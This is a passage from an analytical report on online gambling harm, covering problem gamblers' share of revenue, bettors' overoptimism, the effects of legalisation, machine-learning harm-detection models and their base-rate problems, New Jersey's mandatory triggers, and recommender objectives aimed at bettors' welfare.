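The British records show how much people lost but not whether they had a gambling problem. The study for Connecticut DMHAS estimated that the 1.8% of adults in the state who have a gambling problem supplied 51% of sports-betting revenue. That 1.8% is a share of all adults, whether or not they bet on sports, and only 10.2% of adults had bet on sports in the past year. If everyone with a gambling problem was among those bettors, they would make up about 18% of the group. Their share of revenue would still be disproportionate, but far less so than a comparison of 51% with 1.8% suggests.

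The 51% estimate is less reliable than its precision implies. Researchers mailed invitations to a random sample of addresses for a survey described as being about health and recreation, and 5,259 people responded, a rate of 11.75%. Only 86 had a gambling problem, and presumably fewer of those bet on sports. They reported their own spending from memory. In a group this small, one or two people who bet very large amounts could move the estimate by many percentage points. In the same table, the share from problem gamblers is 21.4% for online casinos, less than half the figure for sports. The British rates are high among online casino players, so this gap looks more like noise than a real difference between the products.

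The link between problem gambling and heavy spending is also somewhat circular, because spending can help determine who is counted as a problem gambler. The Connecticut researchers preferred the Problem and Pathological Gambling Measure to the PGSI. This measure normally requires both impaired control and harm, but it also counts people as problem gamblers if they report some symptoms and gamble as often and spend as much as those who clearly have a problem. Heavy spending can even put someone with no symptoms in the "at-risk" group.

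In the study, problem gamblers account for 21.5% of reported spending on all legal gambling, and at-risk gamblers, who are 4.9% of adults, account for 49.1%. Applying the 21.5% to the state's total gambling revenue gives an estimate of about $400 million a year from problem gamblers. But the survey covered only residents, and about half of casino revenue comes from visitors from other states. The safer finding is that 5.1% of the state's gamblers accounted for 75% of reported spending, which is broadly in line with the British account data.

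*Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, describes a study by Grönroos and colleagues that measured heavy spending and gambling problems separately. Problem gamblers, 2.8% of the sample, accounted for 18.8% of spending, while the 4.2% who spent the most accounted for half. Out of 1,000 gamblers, 28 would have a gambling problem, 42 would be top spenders, and about 12 or 13 would be both. Most top spenders did not have a gambling problem by this measure, and more than half of the problem gamblers were not top spenders.

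Income explains some of this. In Clark's article on the effects of online gambling in America, the researcher Wilbur says much of the spending comes from wealthier "whales", while the people with the most problems are likely to be lower-income "minnows" who gamble smaller amounts. The University of Michigan (2026) reports that bettors with low savings, high debts and past overdrafts spend twice as large a share of their income on sports gambling as better-off bettors. Suppose one person earns $200,000 and loses 1% of it, while another earns $40,000 and loses 2%. The first loses $2,000 and the second $800, so ranking customers by revenue would put the first person higher, even though the second may be the one who misses a rent payment.

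### The case that customers get what they pay for

Most people who gamble seem to be fine. In Britain, 96% of people who gambled in the past year scored below 8 on the PGSI, and about 77% scored zero. The Gambling Commission also reports that 78% felt positive or neutral about their gambling, and that 69% gambled because it is fun. "It is not an investment, it's an entertainment option," says David Forman of the American Gaming Association, the industry's trade body, whom Brown and colleagues quote. On this view, a loss is the price of entertainment. Concentrated spending is also to be expected, because most hobbies have enthusiasts who spend far more than everyone else, and a recommender helps these people find what they like.

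Many American bettors can also afford their losses. Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), a policy brief, gives the average household income of weekly sports bettors as $101,000, compared with $68,000 for the population. Legal apps have not brought an obvious large rise in gambling problems either. Connecticut legalised online casinos and online sports betting in 2021, but its rate of problem gambling was 1.4% in both 2008 and 2023 on the one questionnaire that researchers used in both years.

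The best evidence for the industry comes from Brown and colleagues, who favour taxing it more. They asked frequent sports bettors how much money they would need to stop betting on their usual apps for 30 days. The answers implied that bettors got more out of betting, on average, than they lost by misjudging its cost. The researchers concluded that a ban would probably leave bettors worse off.

Satisfaction surveys are less persuasive than they look because they count every customer equally, however much each one loses. Suppose 95 customers lose £10 each and enjoy it, while five lose £340 each and regret it. Then 95% of customers are happy, but the other 5% supply 64% of the revenue. The British figures also include many people who only play the lottery. And a "neutral" rating is a weak endorsement of something sold as entertainment.

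Harm also extends beyond the people who score 8 or more. Among Britain's past-year gamblers, 6.4% had cut spending on everyday items at least occasionally because of their gambling, and 5.8% had used savings or borrowed money. Only 4.0% scored 8 or more, so some of these people must have scored lower. Partners and relatives can be harmed too, though they never chose to buy the entertainment. According to the Gambling Commission, 43.2% of adults have someone close to them who gambles, and 4.8% of that group, or about 2% of all adults, had suffered a severe consequence such as the breakdown of a relationship.

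Connecticut's rate looks steady partly because the survey method changed. People answered the 2008 survey by telephone and knew it was about gambling, and neither was true in 2023. After the researchers adjusted for this, the rate rose from 1.3% to 1.7%. Without adjustment, the at-risk share rose from 4.1% to 6.7%. Over the same period, the share of adults visiting physical casinos roughly halved, which may have hidden some of the apps' effect.

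The adjusted rate was much higher in 1991, at 3.2%, and the researchers suggest that populations adapt to gambling as the novelty fades and people learn the risks. But one mechanism they list is that people with severe problems leave the gambling population through bankruptcy or suicide, so a falling rate can conceal harm that has already happened.

### What bettors think they are paying

To find out whether sports bettors know how much betting costs them, Brown and colleagues recruited people through social media adverts in the spring of 2024. Participants had to bet at least once a week and to have staked at least $100 in the past 30 days. They linked their betting accounts to the study, which covered six large American sportsbooks, so the researchers could see nearly every bet instead of relying on participants' memories. They also answered three surveys, a month apart. Of the 2,062 people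 who agreed to take part, 444 provided all the data needed for the main analysis. The median participant staked $153 a week.

On average, participants expected to break even on their bets over the next 30 days. They actually lost 7.5 cents per dollar staked. At that rate, someone who stakes $153 a week expecting to break even loses about $600 a year.

The researchers estimated that participants varied widely around this average, with 9% too pessimistic and 10% overestimating their returns by more than 20 cents per dollar. Those who staked the most tended to be less overoptimistic, which helps the industry's case because these customers supply much of the revenue.

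Overoptimism was worst among people who favoured parlays, bets that pay out only if several outcomes all happen, such as a team winning and a particular player scoring the first goal. Participants who put a large share of their money on parlays overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than those who put little on them. The experiment could not establish whether parlays confuse people, since it is hard to combine several probabilities in one's head, or appeal to people who are already too optimistic.

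In either case, the customers who most misjudge the price are buying one of the products that earn operators the most. Stanford IFDM reports that in the few states with separate figures, parlays make up 25% to 35% of the money staked but 60% to 75% of sportsbook revenue. These ranges imply that an operator keeps roughly three to nine times as much from a dollar bet on a parlay as from a dollar bet on anything else. A recommender that ranks bets by expected revenue would tend to favour parlays unless customers were much less likely to choose them. The operator could therefore profit from customers' mistaken beliefs even if the recommender had no information about those beliefs.

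Operators often propose to correct such mistakes by showing people their past results, as DraftKings does with a page called My Stat Sheet. Brown and colleagues gave a random half of participants a summary of what they had won or lost per $100 that year, but the summary did not reduce overoptimism. On average, participants remembered their past returns as slightly worse than they were. They knew that they had lost but expected to do better in the future, perhaps because they attributed their losses to bad luck and their wins to skill.

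### Wanting to bet less

People can understand the cost of a bet and still place more bets than they intended. Brown and colleagues measured this by offering participants a Bet Less Bonus, which paid $6 for every $10 they cut from their average daily stakes over 30 days, up to a limit. That is 2 cents for each dollar they didn't bet.

Someone with perfect self-control would value the bonus only for the money, less the enjoyment given up to earn it. The researchers calculated that this value would average $15.72. Participants valued the bonus at $17.58, so they were willing to give up an extra $1.86 to have a reason to bet less. They expected the bonus to cut their stakes by $274, which makes the extra value about 0.7 cents per dollar not staked. By this measure, poor self-control distorted their betting much less than mistaken beliefs did. Only 2% said they bet because they couldn't stop,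 though 20% thought they bet too much.

Betting apps usually let customers limit their own stakes. The researchers asked another randomly chosen half of participants to pick a weekly limit on each app, and allowed them to enter $9,999,999 if they didn't want one. The limits they chose would have cut betting by an average of 3%. The study's model implied that they would have bet about 8% less without their self-control problems, so the limits would have removed less than half of the excess. Many people seemed reluctant to commit because they didn't know how much they would want to bet in the coming weeks. People without self-control problems almost never set a limit low enough to matter, so the limits mainly affected the people they were meant to help. Outside the experiment, few customers set limits. DraftKings told the Massachusetts regulator that less than 5% of its customers there did.

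These participants were not typical bettors. Their average household income was $156,000, 96% were men and 82% had a degree. Their average PGSI score was 2.9, compared with 6.8 in a national survey of weekly sports bettors. The results therefore probably understate frequent bettors' problems with self-control. The researchers say they did not design the study to examine severe gambling problems.

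The model also roughly estimates how much of the betting served the bettors. A tax of about 5 cents per dollar staked, instead of the current average of 2 cents, would best offset both kinds of mistake and would cut betting by about 30%. Most of the betting would continue, which supports the claim that people enjoy it. But the model treats any bias the researchers didn't measure as a real preference, so 30% may be too low. It also counts a dollar of benefit equally for everyone, although a dollar matters more to someone behind on the rent.

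### What happened after legalisation

The experiment covered a few hundred volunteers for a few months. Researchers can also look for effects in whole populations, because American states have legalised sports betting at different times since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down the federal restrictions. They can compare people in states that legalised it with people in states that hadn't, before and after the change.

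As Stanford IFDM reports, Baker and colleagues (2024) found that saving fell more in states that legalised sports betting than in those that did not. Households already short of money did worst, with more credit card debt and overdrafts. Hollenbeck and colleagues (2026) found that online sports betting lowered credit scores by an average of 12 points and added about one bankruptcy per 10,000 at-risk adults each quarter, or about 400 a year in a state with a million such adults. Most of the people in these averages don't bet on sports, so the effects on those who do are probably much larger.

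If betting were just another form of entertainment, like a cinema ticket, people might pay for it by going out less. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Consequences of America's Big Bet on Sports Gambling*, Baker and colleagues found that gambling households spent more on cable television, entertainment and dining after legalisation. Betting may well have made watching sport more enjoyable, but the money for it seems to have come from savings or credit instead of other leisure spending. Some households may have made that choice knowingly, but bankruptcy is harder to explain as a choice, and so are overdrafts among people who expected to break even.

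Financial records do not show who developed a gambling disorder. Diagnoses would be a better measure, but they miss people who never see a clinician, and they can rise just because more people ask for help. In the British survey, only 47% of gamblers who scored 8 or more had sought support, even though the survey counted help from food banks as well as gambling services. Clark reports that American coroners generally do not record gambling as a factor in suicides, so gambling-related deaths are even harder to trace.

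A more basic limit of the studies is that they cannot isolate the effect of recommenders, because legalisation brought betting apps together with advertising, bonuses, live betting and whatever personalisation each operator used. The results are good evidence that easy access to betting damages some households' finances, but they do not show whether personalisation adds to the damage.

### Separating the recommender from the games and the customers

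To attribute harm to the recommender itself, researchers would have to show that matching games to individuals made things worse. Suppose customers with a personalised casino lobby suffered more harm than customers without one. The lobby might contain more fast games, in which case a fixed list with the same games at the top would do as much harm. Or the operator might have given personalised lobbies to its keenest gamblers, who were already more likely to be harmed.

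A trial could do this by randomly assigning customers to three lobbies. In the fixed lobby, everyone sees the same list. In the personal lobby, each customer sees a ranking based on their own betting. In the swapped lobby, each customer is paired with a randomly chosen customer from the personal lobby and sees that partner's ranking, which changes as the partner plays.

The personal and swapped lobbies would offer the same overall mix of games to similar groups of customers, differing only in whether the ranking was matched to the customer viewing it. If customers in the personal lobby suffered more harm than those in the swapped lobby, the matching would be the cause. If both groups suffered equal harm, but more than customers in the fixed lobby, the mix of games would be the more likely cause.

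As in a trial of bonuses, researchers would need customers' losses with all operators and their PGSI scores a year later. They would also need PGSI scores from the start, to see whether matching does more damage to people already at risk. They would need a log of what each customer saw, in the order they saw it, because a customer who never opens the lobby cannot be affected by its ranking.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose 3.0% of customers in the swapped lobby and 3.5% in the personal lobby score 8 or more on the PGSI a year later. Researchers would need answers from about 20,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If customers answered at the same rate as people in Connecticut, the operator would have to enrol nearly 170,000 per group. Most academic studies could not enrol that many people, but a large app could, and Dream11 has already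 tested a recommender on 6 million users.

Researchers could collect some of this without an operator's help. Brown and colleagues got access to sportsbook accounts from the bettors themselves, and the same method could track losses across several apps. But account histories contain only the bets people placed. The operator's own logs record which games and offers the app showed them first, including any they ignored.

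## Predicting which customers are being harmed

A harm model uses an operator's records of deposits and bets to estimate how likely each customer is to have a gambling problem. Engineers train it much as they train a recommender, on past data from many customers. The app automatically records the clicks and bets that a recommender can learn from, but a harm model also needs labels showing which customers were being harmed, and every available source of those labels is flawed.

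### Inputs and labels

The models use summaries of recent activity, such as the number of deposits, the amount staked, the length of sessions and the number of cancelled withdrawals. Records do not show why someone made a deposit, so researchers look for signs of chasing losses, such as several deposits in one session. A customer who deposits £20, loses it and deposits £50 ten minutes later is more likely to be chasing losses than one who makes the same deposits on different weekends.

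Many researchers take their labels from customers' answers to the PGSI, but customers may hide their problems or answer carelessly. Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, dropped 519 of 2,130 respondents who spent a minute or less on the nine questions. These included eight of the ten people with the maximum score of 27, probably because some people click the same answer for every question. The PGSI also covers a year of gambling with every company, while the model's inputs usually cover a shorter period with one company. Someone who bets heavily elsewhere can therefore have a high score but little betting activity in the inputs.

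Self-exclusion, in which customers ask an operator to block them, is an easier label to collect because operators already record it. But Auer and Griffiths describe a study of 7,732 self-excluders by Catania and Griffiths, which found that half of those who chose a six-month exclusion had opened their accounts less than a week earlier. About 19% had gambled for less than a day. Some may have wanted only to close an account, and a day of betting provides little data for a model. Many people with gambling problems also never exclude themselves. Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warn that self-exclusion may capture only a small portion of those being harmed.

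An operator can also label customers as harmed if its staff decided to intervene with them. The model then learns to identify the customers staff notice. If staff review only customers who deposit large sums, the model will rate small depositors as safe, and it will still look accurate when the operator checks it against the same staff's decisions.

### A test on 1,611 online gamblers

Auer and Griffiths used PGSI scores from customers of a North American website that offers lottery games, casino games, bingo and sports betting. The 1,611 people who remained after the speed check had an average age of 55, and 209 of them (13%) scored 8 or more. The rate was 18% among those who played casino games and 8% among those who did not.

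The researchers left out 648 people who played only the lottery, because a model could have done well just by learning that such people seldom report problems. That left 963 customers, of whom 168 had a gambling problem. For each one, the researchers computed 23 features, including age, gender and summaries of the previous 30 days' activity. The largest gap was in the average amount of money bet, which was €20.63 for people with a gambling problem and €4.01 for the others. Those with a problem were also younger, deposited more often and had longer sessions:

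| Average over 30 days | No gambling problem | Gambling problem |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 56 | 48 |
| Deposits | 14 | 34 |
| Deposits per session | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Session length | 23 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Share of stakes on casino games | 59% | 70% |
| Days with gambling | 15 | 16 |

The two groups gambled on almost the same number of days, so gambling frequency alone would have given a model little information for telling them apart.

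Auer and Griffiths trained five types of model on 80% of the customers and tested them on the rest. Logistic regression, the simplest of the five, did best by one common measure. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Each extra deposit, for example, raised the odds of a gambling problem by 1.8%, so 20 extra deposits raised them by about 43% if everything else stayed the same.

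Logistic regression achieved an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.789, meaning it had a 78.9% chance of scoring a randomly chosen problem gambler above a randomly chosen other customer. Random guessing would achieve 0.5. The model did less well at picking out individuals. It identified 52% of the problem gamblers, and only 23% of the people it flagged had a gambling problem.

These percentages are consistent with a test group of 193 customers, 29 of them problem gamblers, in which the model flagged 65 people, 15 of them correctly. With so few cases, the share of problem gamblers it would catch in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 69%. The model classified 67% of customers correctly, but software that flagged nobody would have classified 85% correctly. The threshold may also have been poorly chosen, since a model with this AUC would typically catch about 73% of problem gamblers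 at the same rate of false alarms.

The paper concludes that behaviour alone is enough to identify problem gambling, without data on how much money people bet or lose. A model that didn't need data on money could work in countries with different incomes, but the evidence for the paper's conclusion is weak. In the statistical test behind it, the model with all 23 features fitted worse than the one with only behavioural features. That cannot happen when both models are fitted to the same customers in the standard way, because the larger model could give the extra features zero weight. The researchers may have measured the fit on the held-out customers, where extra features can hurt a model trained on a small sample. The average amount bet per day was among the most useful features in their random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

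Auer and Griffiths also tried to identify 44 people who reported especially serious harm. In the test group, logistic regression identified 60% of such people, but 95% of the people it flagged had not reported harm that serious. The published figures imply that the test group contained only about five people who had. The study covers a single operator, and both researchers work as consultants to gambling companies on protecting players.

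Other groups have reported better results. In Quebec, a team led by Murch reached an AUC of 0.84 with 9,145 customers of the provincial gambling site. Auer and Griffiths point out that this sample included many people who had hardly gambled in the weeks before the survey, and such people are easy to classify as safe. A model with an AUC of 0.75 among active customers would have an overall AUC of 0.875 if half of the people without problems were inactive and it always ranked them as lowest risk, even though it sorted active gamblers no better.

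Perrot and colleagues (2022) applied a model to account data from 8,172 French gamblers who bet on poker, horse races or sports. It correctly identified 85% of problem gamblers and 84% of people who scored zero on the PGSI, but only 24% of those who scored 1 to 4 and 12% of those who scored 5 to 7. Early detection depends on identifying these middle groups, because they include people whose gambling is starting to do damage.

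Operators already use such systems, often because the law requires it. Germany's gambling treaty requires automated early detection, according to Greo Evidence Insights' *Leveraging AI to protect people who gamble*. Auer and Griffiths report that Britain, Spain, Sweden, Denmark and Ontario also require operators to assess customers' risk. In many places, they write, a high risk rating excludes a customer from marketing, bonuses or certain products.

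### What a flag is worth

Even a good model produces many false alarms when few customers have the problem it looks for. Suppose 3% of an operator's customers have a gambling problem. A model flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 90% of everyone else (its specificity). For 1,000 customers, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling problem | 24 | 6 | 30 |
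| No gambling problem | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

Only 24 of the 121 flags (20%) are correct. The model wrongly flags one in ten customers without a problem, but there are so many of these customers that they account for most of the flags. With the sensitivity and specificity of Auer and Griffiths's logistic regression, about 16 of 311 flags (5%) would be correct.

The same model's flags are correct much more often where gambling problems are more common. At least 20% of British online slots players score 8 or more on the PGSI. Among 1,000 such players, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 160 people with a gambling problem and 80 without, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. An operator that reports how often its flags are correct should therefore also report which customers it tested the model on.

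Whether 20% is good enough depends on what the operator does about the customers it flags. With four false flags for every correct one, an action does more good than harm only if it helps each person with a problem more than four times as much as it harms each person without one. Closing accounts may well do more harm than good, because it would shut out 97 people who may enjoy betting and can afford it, while some of the 24 people with a problem would open an account with a rival.

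Withholding bonuses costs wrongly flagged customers much less. Suppose a £10 bonus would raise each problem gambler's monthly losses by £60, as it did for the invented customer B. Withholding it from everyone flagged would prevent £1,440 of losses among the 24 problem gamblers and deprive the other 97 customers of bonuses worth at most £970. A model could therefore be useful for deciding who should not receive bonuses even if four out of five of its flags are wrong.

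An operator can also use the flag to decide whose account a person should review. If a reviewer caught 80% of the real cases and cleared 90% of the others, about 19 of the 24 correct flags and 10 of the 97 false ones would remain, so about two-thirds of the remaining flags would be correct. But this assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A reviewer who looks at the same deposits would probably repeat many of the model's mistakes, whereas a phone call could reveal something new, such as whether the customer can pay the rent.

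### What gamblers want from detection

Murch and colleagues asked 107 Canadian online gamblers to judge 36 hypothetical detection tools. Bar charts showed how often each tool missed people with gambling problems and how often it wrongly flagged people without them, with separate results for younger and older people. Participants rated whether each tool worked well, was fair and was ready for real use.

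Participants gave higher ratings to tools that made fewer mistakes of either kind. When judging how well a tool worked, they cared more about missed problem gamblers than about false alarms. They also gave tools lower ratings for treating one age group worse, even when the overall error rates were the same. Participants' own PGSI scores made no clear difference, though only 14 participants scored 8 or more.

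The researchers propose that a tool should have a sensitivity of at least about 74% and a specificity of at least about 69% before anyone uses it. They found that few published models met this standard. The logistic regression that Auer and Griffiths tested would narrowly meet the specificity threshold but clearly miss the sensitivity threshold.

These minimums are less reliable than they appear. They are averages across tools that a statistical model predicted participants would comfortably accept, so some acceptable tools scored below them. The model also predicted comfortable acceptance for only 132 of 3,792 ratings, which came from 22 participants, presumably the ones who rated most tools generously.

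The charts also left out the base rate. At 3% prevalence, a tool that just met the proposed standard would flag about 319 of 1,000 customers, and about 22 of those flags (7%) would be correct. Participants might have been less willing to accept the tool if they had seen those numbers, and Murch and colleagues acknowledge that presenting counts could change people's views. The instructions said that the tool could help counsellors reach people sooner. People might accept that many wrong flags for offers of help but not for account closures.

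It is hard to treat age groups fairly because younger customers are more likely to have gambling problems. In Auer and Griffiths's logistic regression, each extra year of age reduced the odds of a gambling problem by 4%. If a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old had otherwise identical records, the younger customer's predicted odds would be about five times as high. Using age this way may improve overall accuracy, but it makes older people with problems easier to miss.

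The researchers report that their random forest's accuracy was similar across age groups, at 85% to 89%. This is weak evidence that it detects problem gambling equally well at every age, because in the main test it identified only about three of the 29 problem gamblers. Nearly all its correct predictions were for people without a gambling problem, so it could have missed every older problem gambler and still had high accuracy.

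Even if a tool has the same error rates for every age group, its flags will be less reliable in groups where gambling problems are rarer. Suppose 10% of younger customers and 2% of older ones have a gambling problem, and the tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups. About 47% of the younger customers it flags would have a problem, but only 14% of the older ones would. An operator could make the flags for older customers more reliable by raising their threshold, but the tool would then miss more of those who need help. For a mild action such as withholding bonuses, equal sensitivity seems the better goal, because a missed case usually does more harm than a false alarm.

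A model's accuracy can also decline after launch, as new games and customers change normal betting patterns. Murch and colleagues recommend retesting models regularly, which requires collecting new PGSI scores.

### New Jersey's fixed triggers

A regulator can list warning signs that every operator must act on, instead of training a model. New Jersey began with voluntary guidelines, which all 50 of its online casino and sportsbook brands had agreed to follow by February 2023, according to Vixio's *New Jersey Regulator Urges National Adoption Of Responsible Gambling Standards*. *New Jersey makes gambling addiction safeguards mandatory* (Janoski, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it became the first American state to require monitoring for such signs. *New Jersey Makes Online Problem Gambling Triggers Mandatory* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the final rule has ten triggers and is softer than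 the draft.

The table compares the guidelines in the New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's *Responsible Gaming (RG) Best Practices* with the September 2025 draft described in Focus Gaming News' *New Jersey proposes mandatory responsible gaming rules*. The draft also let operators and the regulator add their own triggers.

| Warning sign | Guidelines | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits in 24 hours | Over $10,000 | Same |
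| Deposits in 90 days | Over $100,000 | Same |
| Total staked in 90 days | Over $1 million | Same |
| Opening the self-exclusion page without finishing | Once | Three times in 30 days |
| Asking for a second break | Within 45 days | Within 45 days of the first one ending |
| Raising limits | Three requests in 24 hours | Three increases in a row within seven days |
| Cancelling withdrawals | "Continuous" | Three times in 10 days |
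| Time on the site | Up 50% on the previous two weeks | Same |
| Sessions ending with under $1 | Several in a week | Two in a week |
| Sessions with increased betting | Several in a week | Two in a week |

On 9 October 2026 New York's regulator proposed a rule that would in effect adopt New Jersey's thresholds, as Pearson (2026) reports in *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*. DraftKings says it already follows those thresholds.

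Fixed triggers are easy to understand and check. An inspector can search an operator's records for everyone who deposited more than $10,000 in a day and ask what the company did about each one. With a model, the inspector would first have to judge whether the scores were any good. But a fixed trigger treats each sign of harm separately and doesn't account for what a customer can afford, whereas a model can combine several weak signs.

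The $10,000 trigger misses most people of ordinary means. Someone who earns $40,000 a year would have to deposit a quarter of their annual pay in one day to set it off. A customer could deposit $1,100 every day for 90 days, or $99,000 in total, without crossing either deposit threshold. The ProPublica reporter who imitated a problem gambler on DraftKings had a budget of $22,000 for ten weeks and would have had to deposit nearly half of it within 24 hours to set off the trigger. But a millionaire who deposits $15,000 for a big match sets it off even if losing the money would make no difference to them.

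Research on low-risk gambling puts the threshold for higher risk far lower. In a study of 1,772 online casino players, summarised by Auer and Griffiths, Louderback and colleagues found that people who lost at least €26.11 a month had a higher risk of gambling problems. So did those who spent more than 6.71% of their annual income on online bets, which is about $2,700 for someone earning $40,000.

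Lowering the trigger to €26 would flag far too many people. At the average rate of loss, the median bettor in Brown and colleagues' experiment would lose about $50 a month, so the trigger would flag more than half of the participants. A threshold based on income would be better targeted, but operators usually don't know what their customers earn. They can instead compare deposits with a customer's own past, as FanDuel's Real-Time Check-In does, though this can miss someone who has been overspending since the day they joined.

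The behavioural triggers do more to protect customers who bet small amounts. Auer and Griffiths cite research showing that problem gamblers regularly empty their accounts. Someone who keeps losing $50 deposits would set off the trigger for sessions that end with under $1, but so would a casual fan who deposits $10 for each of two matches in a week and loses both bets. These triggers therefore have the same base-rate problem as a model. Measuring the size of that problem would require PGSI scores from customers who set off each trigger and from a random sample of those who did not.

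### What happens after a flag

New Jersey handles false alarms by starting with a review and mild steps. Janoski reports that Jamie McKelvey, the regulator's responsible gaming coordinator, said a trigger does not automatically mean a customer has a problem. The operator has to examine the customer's activity and decide whether the customer is at risk.

Under the 2025 draft, the operator would contact the customer by email or a similar method in phase one. In phase two, it would block betting until the customer had watched an approved video about responsible gambling. In phase three, the company's responsible gaming lead would speak to the customer. If the lead couldn't reach the customer after three phone calls, the operator would suspend the account until they had spoken (New Jersey Register, 2025). If the lead then found signs of problem gambling, the operator would close the account.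 The final rule keeps the requirements for the conversation and the closure.

The draft would also have barred direct marketing to customers on the at-risk list. Customers could leave the list after 180 days without setting off a trigger. As the base-rate example shows, barring marketing is a sensible use of a weak signal. But the operator decides who is at risk, so it also decides whether to give up revenue from its best customers. *New York Wants Sportsbooks To Pursue You More Sustainably* (2026), a critique of New York's similar proposal, compares this to letting "the fox" guard the henhouse.

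It is unclear how much these steps reduce gambling. Auer and Griffiths cite their own earlier studies, in which people gambled less money after personalised messages about signs such as rising spending, heavy losses or gambling at night, but their summary gives no effect sizes for these messages. They also report that when customers were sent a message encouraging them to withdraw money after a large win, about 38% withdrew some on the day they read it. They compared these customers with similar ones who did not get the message, but the summary omits how many of the comparison group withdrew money. If, for example, 30% did, the message added only 8 percentage points. Customers can also cancel a withdrawal and bet the money, which New Jersey's draft would have prevented for three days.

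Simple before-and-after comparisons can make almost any message look effective, because operators flag people when their gambling is unusually heavy. Suppose a customer who normally deposits £100 a week deposits £400 one week and gets a warning message. If deposits fall to £120 the next week, the message may appear to have cut them by 70%, even though they might have fallen as far without it.

Studies of spending limits have a similar weakness. Auer and Griffiths cite evidence that people spend less after setting a limit, but some of them set it because they had already decided to cut back. Brown and colleagues' randomised experiment is a better guide. The limits its participants chose would have cut betting by only about 3%. The experiment did not test limits for people whom a model had flagged, and a compulsory limit could have a much larger effect.

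There is even less evidence on automated prompts and phone calls. Greo Evidence Insights describes the evidence on AI-driven nudges as limited and warns that they could make harmful behaviour worse without careful human oversight. McKelvey said of New Jersey's conversations with customers that "we're hoping it will be more personalized". That hope is a reason to try the conversations, but it isn't evidence that they work.

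New Jersey could test whether a call works better than an email by randomly choosing which one flagged customers get first. If 40% of those who got an email set off another trigger within 90 days, about 1,500 customers in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 35% among those who got a call. The regulator would need to track these customers' betting with every licensed company. Each operator keeps its own at-risk list, so unless operators share their lists, a customer whose account is closed by one could open an account with another the same night, while the first operator recorded a fall in losses to zero.

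## Objectives and constraints that could protect the bettor

A harm model can flag customers only once their betting looks worrying, and by then a recommender may have shown them fast games for months. An operator could act earlier by changing what the recommender maximises or limiting what it can show. The natural alternative to revenue is the customer's welfare, but this is hard to measure because most of an operator's data records what customers did, and people often do things they later regret.

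### Why behaviour is a poor measure of welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without meaning to. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest would rather the host took it away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad, but the host can't tell the two cases apart by how much the guest eats.

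Their model gives each user of an app two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and gets value from the content until it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- *W* is the value of doing something else instead.
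- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The part of a session that the reflective self wants lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items. These bring no value and cost *W* each, because the user could be doing something else. So:

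expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the utility would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. With no moreishness (*p* = 0), a session lasts 10 items and the user's utility is 10. If engineers make the content interesting for longer, raising *q* to 0.95, the session doubles to 20 items and utility rises to 20. If they instead raise *p* to about 0.91, the app records the same 20-item session, but utility falls to zero.

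Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no utility. If the app becomes any more moreish, the user quits "cold turkey". The operator sees engagement climb steadily and then stop, and a betting company's retention model could respond with a free bet.

Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises from 2 to 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, utility is highest when *p* is about 0.68, where sessions last 12 items. Sessions are longest, at about 30 items, when *p* is about 0.95, but utility there is zero. A recommender that avoided all temptation would therefore leave this user worse off than one that allowed some.

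The model's assumptions are too favourable to the app for a model of betting. It assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy and only misreads their behaviour, whereas a betting operator earns money from the unwanted bets. Customers lose money as well as time on those bets. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how much they will gain from opening the app. Overoptimistic bettors, like many in Brown and colleagues' experiment, overestimate this gain, so they may keep opening an app that makes them worse off. Finally, the model omits the way addiction makes later temptation stronger, and it can't represent chasing losses because it treats each item as independent of the last.

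Users can try to correct an algorithm by ignoring content they expect to regret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) calculates how consistently they must do this. On the invented menu of four products, a visit lasts 600 bets on the slot and two on the pre-match bet. If the algorithm were rewarded for the number of bets, a customer who always accepted the pre-match bet would have to refuse the slot more than 299 times in 300 before showing the pre-match bet produced a higher average reward. Few people who struggle to resist slots could refuse them that consistently.

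### Recommenders that learn from surveys and delayed outcomes

An app can ask people what they thought of the content it recommended. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Kuaishou does this on its short-video platform. Under some videos, the app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". It shows the question in about 0.5% of views, and viewers respond less than 2% of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

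Clicks and watch time would normally swamp such sparse data. The engineers therefore gave the survey answers their own small set of parameters, and added a term to the training that pushes the main ranking to put satisfying videos above dissatisfying ones:

total error = behaviour error + λ₁ × survey error + λ₂ × alignment error

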